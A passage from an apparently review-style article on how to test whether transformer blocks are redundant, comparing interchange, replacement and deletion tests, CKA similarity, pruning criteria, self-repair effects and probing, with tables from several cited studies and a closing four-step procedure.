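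The tests can disagree because interchange tests whether the order of two blocks matters, while replacement tests whether they do the same thing. In toy model A, the blocks turn 3 into 6 by adding 1 and then 2. Exchanging them still gives 6, so they pass the interchange test perfectly, although the model needs both. They fail the replacement test, because copying one over the other gives 5 or 7. In toy model C, the first block adds nothing, so deleting it does no harm. But it fails the replacement test badly, because a copy of the second block in its place gives 9 instead of 6. Neither passing the interchange test nor failing the replacement test establishes whether a model needs a block.

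In GPT-2 Medium, the two tests gave about the same divergence for the most similar blocks. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia tested 102 pairs of blocks that were at most three places apart. Eighteen pairs had a divergence below 0.10 when the blocks were interchanged, but none did when one block replaced the other. For example, the divergence for blocks 25 and 26 was 0.056 by interchange and 0.334 by replacement. Training seems to produce much of this gap. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average difference between the two measures grew from 0.034 with random weights to 0.403 at the end of training.

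Garcia then used each test to choose blocks for deletion. The table shows how much the deletions raised perplexity on Wikipedia text. Trial deletion means deleting the block whose absence does the least harm, then retesting the remaining blocks before deleting the next.

| Basis for choosing blocks | Qwen3-8B, one block | Qwen3-8B, three blocks | Llama 3.1 8B, one block | Llama 3.1 8B, three blocks |
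|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| Trial deletion | 2.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 28.3% |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, the choice of test made a large difference, and using the replacement test to choose which blocks to remove worked worse than choosing at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, the interchange and replacement tests worked equally well. But with three blocks removed, neither did better than random choice, so their agreement is not evidence that either had found redundant blocks.

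Garcia concludes that interchange is the safer guide when the two tests differ as in Qwen3-8B. The evidence is mixed. The 10.2% comes from a version that took all three blocks from a single stretch of the network. A version that spread them out raised perplexity by 15.3%, only slightly less than the random choice. Across pairs of blocks in Qwen3-8B, replacement scores tracked the damage from deleting a block more closely than interchange scores did (rank correlation 0.78, versus 0.62). Replacement was therefore the better guide to blocks in general, even though its top choices were poor.

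### Similar representations and different functions

CKA, which compares whole representations, was a poor way to choose which blocks to delete from Qwen3-8B. When Garcia deleted the single block chosen using CKA, perplexity rose by 9.6%, and deleting the three chosen this way raised it by 24.3%. Both increases were larger than those from deleting randomly chosen blocks.

High similarity is weak evidence because the stream usually changes little from one block to the next, whatever the update contains. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* that a series of different vision transformer blocks, each making a small change, would produce groups of similar outputs. Other researchers had taken such groups as a sign that the network repeats one operation. Tomar and colleagues trained a single block to reproduce the combined effect of each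 group of blocks, then replaced the group with it. A group can therefore be replaceable even if its blocks all differ.

Merging two blocks is even harder, because blocks can compute nearly the same thing with incompatible weights. In Garcia's replacement test, blocks 4 and 5 were the most similar pair in GPT-2 Medium. Deleting block 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, but merging the two by averaging their weights raised it by 677%.

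However, similarity is sometimes a good guide to which blocks can be removed. In one of the 3D networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the CKA between the start and end of a run of blocks predicted the damage from deleting that run with a correlation of about 0.9. The removable regions were also in similar places across three networks, four datasets and seven measures of accuracy. Redundancy seems to be more stable in some kinds of network than in others.

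### The data and objective used to choose blocks

Zhang and colleagues contrast this stability with a study of language models. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose blocks to remove from three models with about 8 billion parameters, either to keep perplexity low on web text or to preserve the model's preference for the right answers to common-sense questions. The perplexity criterion mostly selected runs of neighbouring blocks in the middle and later parts of the stack, while the common-sense criterion selected more scattered ones.

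The results also depended on the measure used to compare the pruned models. When the simplest search method removed nine blocks from Qwen3 8B, average perplexity rose from 16 to 32 if it chose the blocks by the perplexity criterion, and to 54,071 if it used the common-sense criterion. But the two pruned models scored almost the same on six common-sense tests, at 54.7% and 53.3%, down from 74.1% before pruning.

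Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy is not a fixed property of a block. But they changed the objective and the data together, so they can't tell which matters more, and they used only one random seed. The criterion mattered less for accuracy than for perplexity. Changing it altered average accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points, while changing the search method altered it by up to 7.5.

### Blocks that seem to do harm

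Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, makes the bolder claim that some blocks make a model worse. Wietrzykowski tested SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 blocks and 135 million parameters, and identified blocks 14 and 17 as "anti-layers". One test replaced a block's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. Another added random noise to the weights, half as large as their own variation. The table shows the change in perplexity for some of the blocks.

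| Block | Average of neighbours | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +8.3% | −6% |
| 11 | +63,419% | +19,030% |
| 14 | +5.0% | −14% |
| 17 | −0.6% | −18% |
| 24 | +115% | +19% |
| 29 | 0.0% | +5,604% |

The tests agree that block 11 is vital but disagree about whether block 14 is harmful, since averaging it made the model worse. Averaging block 17 improved the model only very slightly. Noise lowered perplexity for blocks 14 and 17, but also for block 5, which Wietrzykowski classes as merely redundant. The last block, 29, has only one neighbour, so its 0.0% probably means the averaging test left it unchanged.

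Noise of this size leaves much of a block's original computation in place, so the improvement suggests that a slightly noisy version of the block suited the test sentences better, not that the model would perform better without the block. There were only ten test sentences, and a block that makes those ten less probable may help with other text. Deleting each block and measuring perplexity on thousands of sentences would be a more direct test. Wietrzykowski acknowledges that the study analysed a single small model, that ten sentences can't cover everything a model does, and that the finding of harmful blocks needs to be confirmed in other models.

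### Self-repair

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because later components may offset the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, they calculated how much the part's output contributed directly to the score of the most likely next token. They then ablated the part by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how far that token's score fell. For most prompts and blocks, the score fell by less than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to fall by more because ablation may also disrupt later blocks. In their examples, ablating attention in block 18 made attention in block 20 contribute more.

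Some of this repair is rescaling. If ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, the final normalisation magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimated that this restores about 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, for the tokens where the head matters most. They also found that self-repair varies widely from case to case.

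Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already active and working against it, rather than held in reserve. Suppose that toy model B starts with 3, its first block adds 10, and its second block always subtracts 70% of what the first adds. The output is 3 + 10 − 7 = 6. Without the first block, the second has nothing to subtract, so the output is 3. Ablation therefore lowers the output by only 3, even though the first block had added 10 and no reserve component switched on.

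To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gave four models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, they gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from one or two key neurons, and measured how much later components supported the right answer. A reserve component would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. A counterweight would respond in proportion throughout:

contribution = fixed part + γ × signal strength

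Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning that their γ was negative. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at three signal strengths also predicted their contributions at two others well, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. However, the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

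A block can also partly cancel the previous block's update when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven model families and found that in five of them, the updates of adjacent blocks had an average cosine of about −0.2. If two such updates are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. A block's update can therefore look large partly because it contains material that the next block will remove.

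The amount of repair can also depend on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads retrieve "Mary", and others hold its score down. The researchers compared the models at a point where ablating retrieval heads had directly cut "Mary"'s score lead over "John" by 0.5. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the lead ended up slightly larger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead was still about 0.38 smaller. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads were useless in the small model and important in the large one.

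The difference fits the idea that the suppressing heads act as counterweights. They normally subtracted about 1.1 from the lead in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had much more suppression that could be lifted. Weaker suppression accounts for only part of the repair. In GPT-2 XL, with ten retrieval heads ablated, it supplied 0.32 of the 0.97 restored, while other components supplied 0.51.

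Repair can also hide damage from compression. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model to very low precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the lead fell by only 0.54.

### Information that a probe can read

Probes tend to make a component look more important than it is. The residual stream can carry information from earlier blocks long after the model has stopped using it, and some of that information may never have affected the answer. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy can come from its own training rather than from what the network has learned. If the activations identify each word, a flexible probe can memorise which words are nouns, even if the network never groups words that way.

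Hewitt and Liang's control tasks help detect when a probe is memorising labels. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy. If it also learns scrambled labels with 90% accuracy, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its success is weak evidence about the activations. If it gets only 40% on the scrambled labels, the activations must make the real labels much easier to learn. Showing whether the network uses that information still requires an intervention.

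### Attention heads that failed to transfer their role

A component can pass both kinds of test and still not have the role people attribute to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, item comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times.

In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time questions, but by no more than 0.486 on any other kind of question. A probe could read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's own activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Together, these results might suggest that the leading head carries an instruction such as "add these times".

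Quirke tested this by copying the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying general information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

Quirke lists eight cases, each a single head or a group of heads, in which restoring activations at the prompt repaired most of the damage. None transferred the operation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke stresses that the test doesn't prove the models lack a transferable representation. A related method raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly gave the opposite instruction. The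 head experiments also had to overcome the target prompt's own instruction, so the test may have been too hard even for a head that does represent the operation.

### A procedure for claims about blocks

Researchers can avoid many of these errors by making four checks before they call a block redundant. Block 17 of Qwen3-8B is a useful example because interchange, trial deletion and Block Influence all ranked it as the best single block to remove.

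1. Name the measure and the data. "Deleting block 17 raises perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.5%" is a claim that others can check, while "block 17 is redundant" is not.
2. Use at least two interventions that can go wrong in different ways, such as deleting the block and replacing its output with its output on another input. If the results differ, report both. Check too whether later blocks change their contributions, since self-repair may be hiding part of the effect.
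3. Test the model on material that played no part in choosing the block, and include tasks in which it has to produce an answer. In Garcia's tests, Qwen3-8B without block 17 kept about 96% of its score on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. It kept only 75% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.
4. Do the same to several randomly chosen blocks. Deleting block 10, Garcia's random choice, raised perplexity by 6.6%, so block 17 was easier to spare than that one. A single random block reveals little about the other 34.
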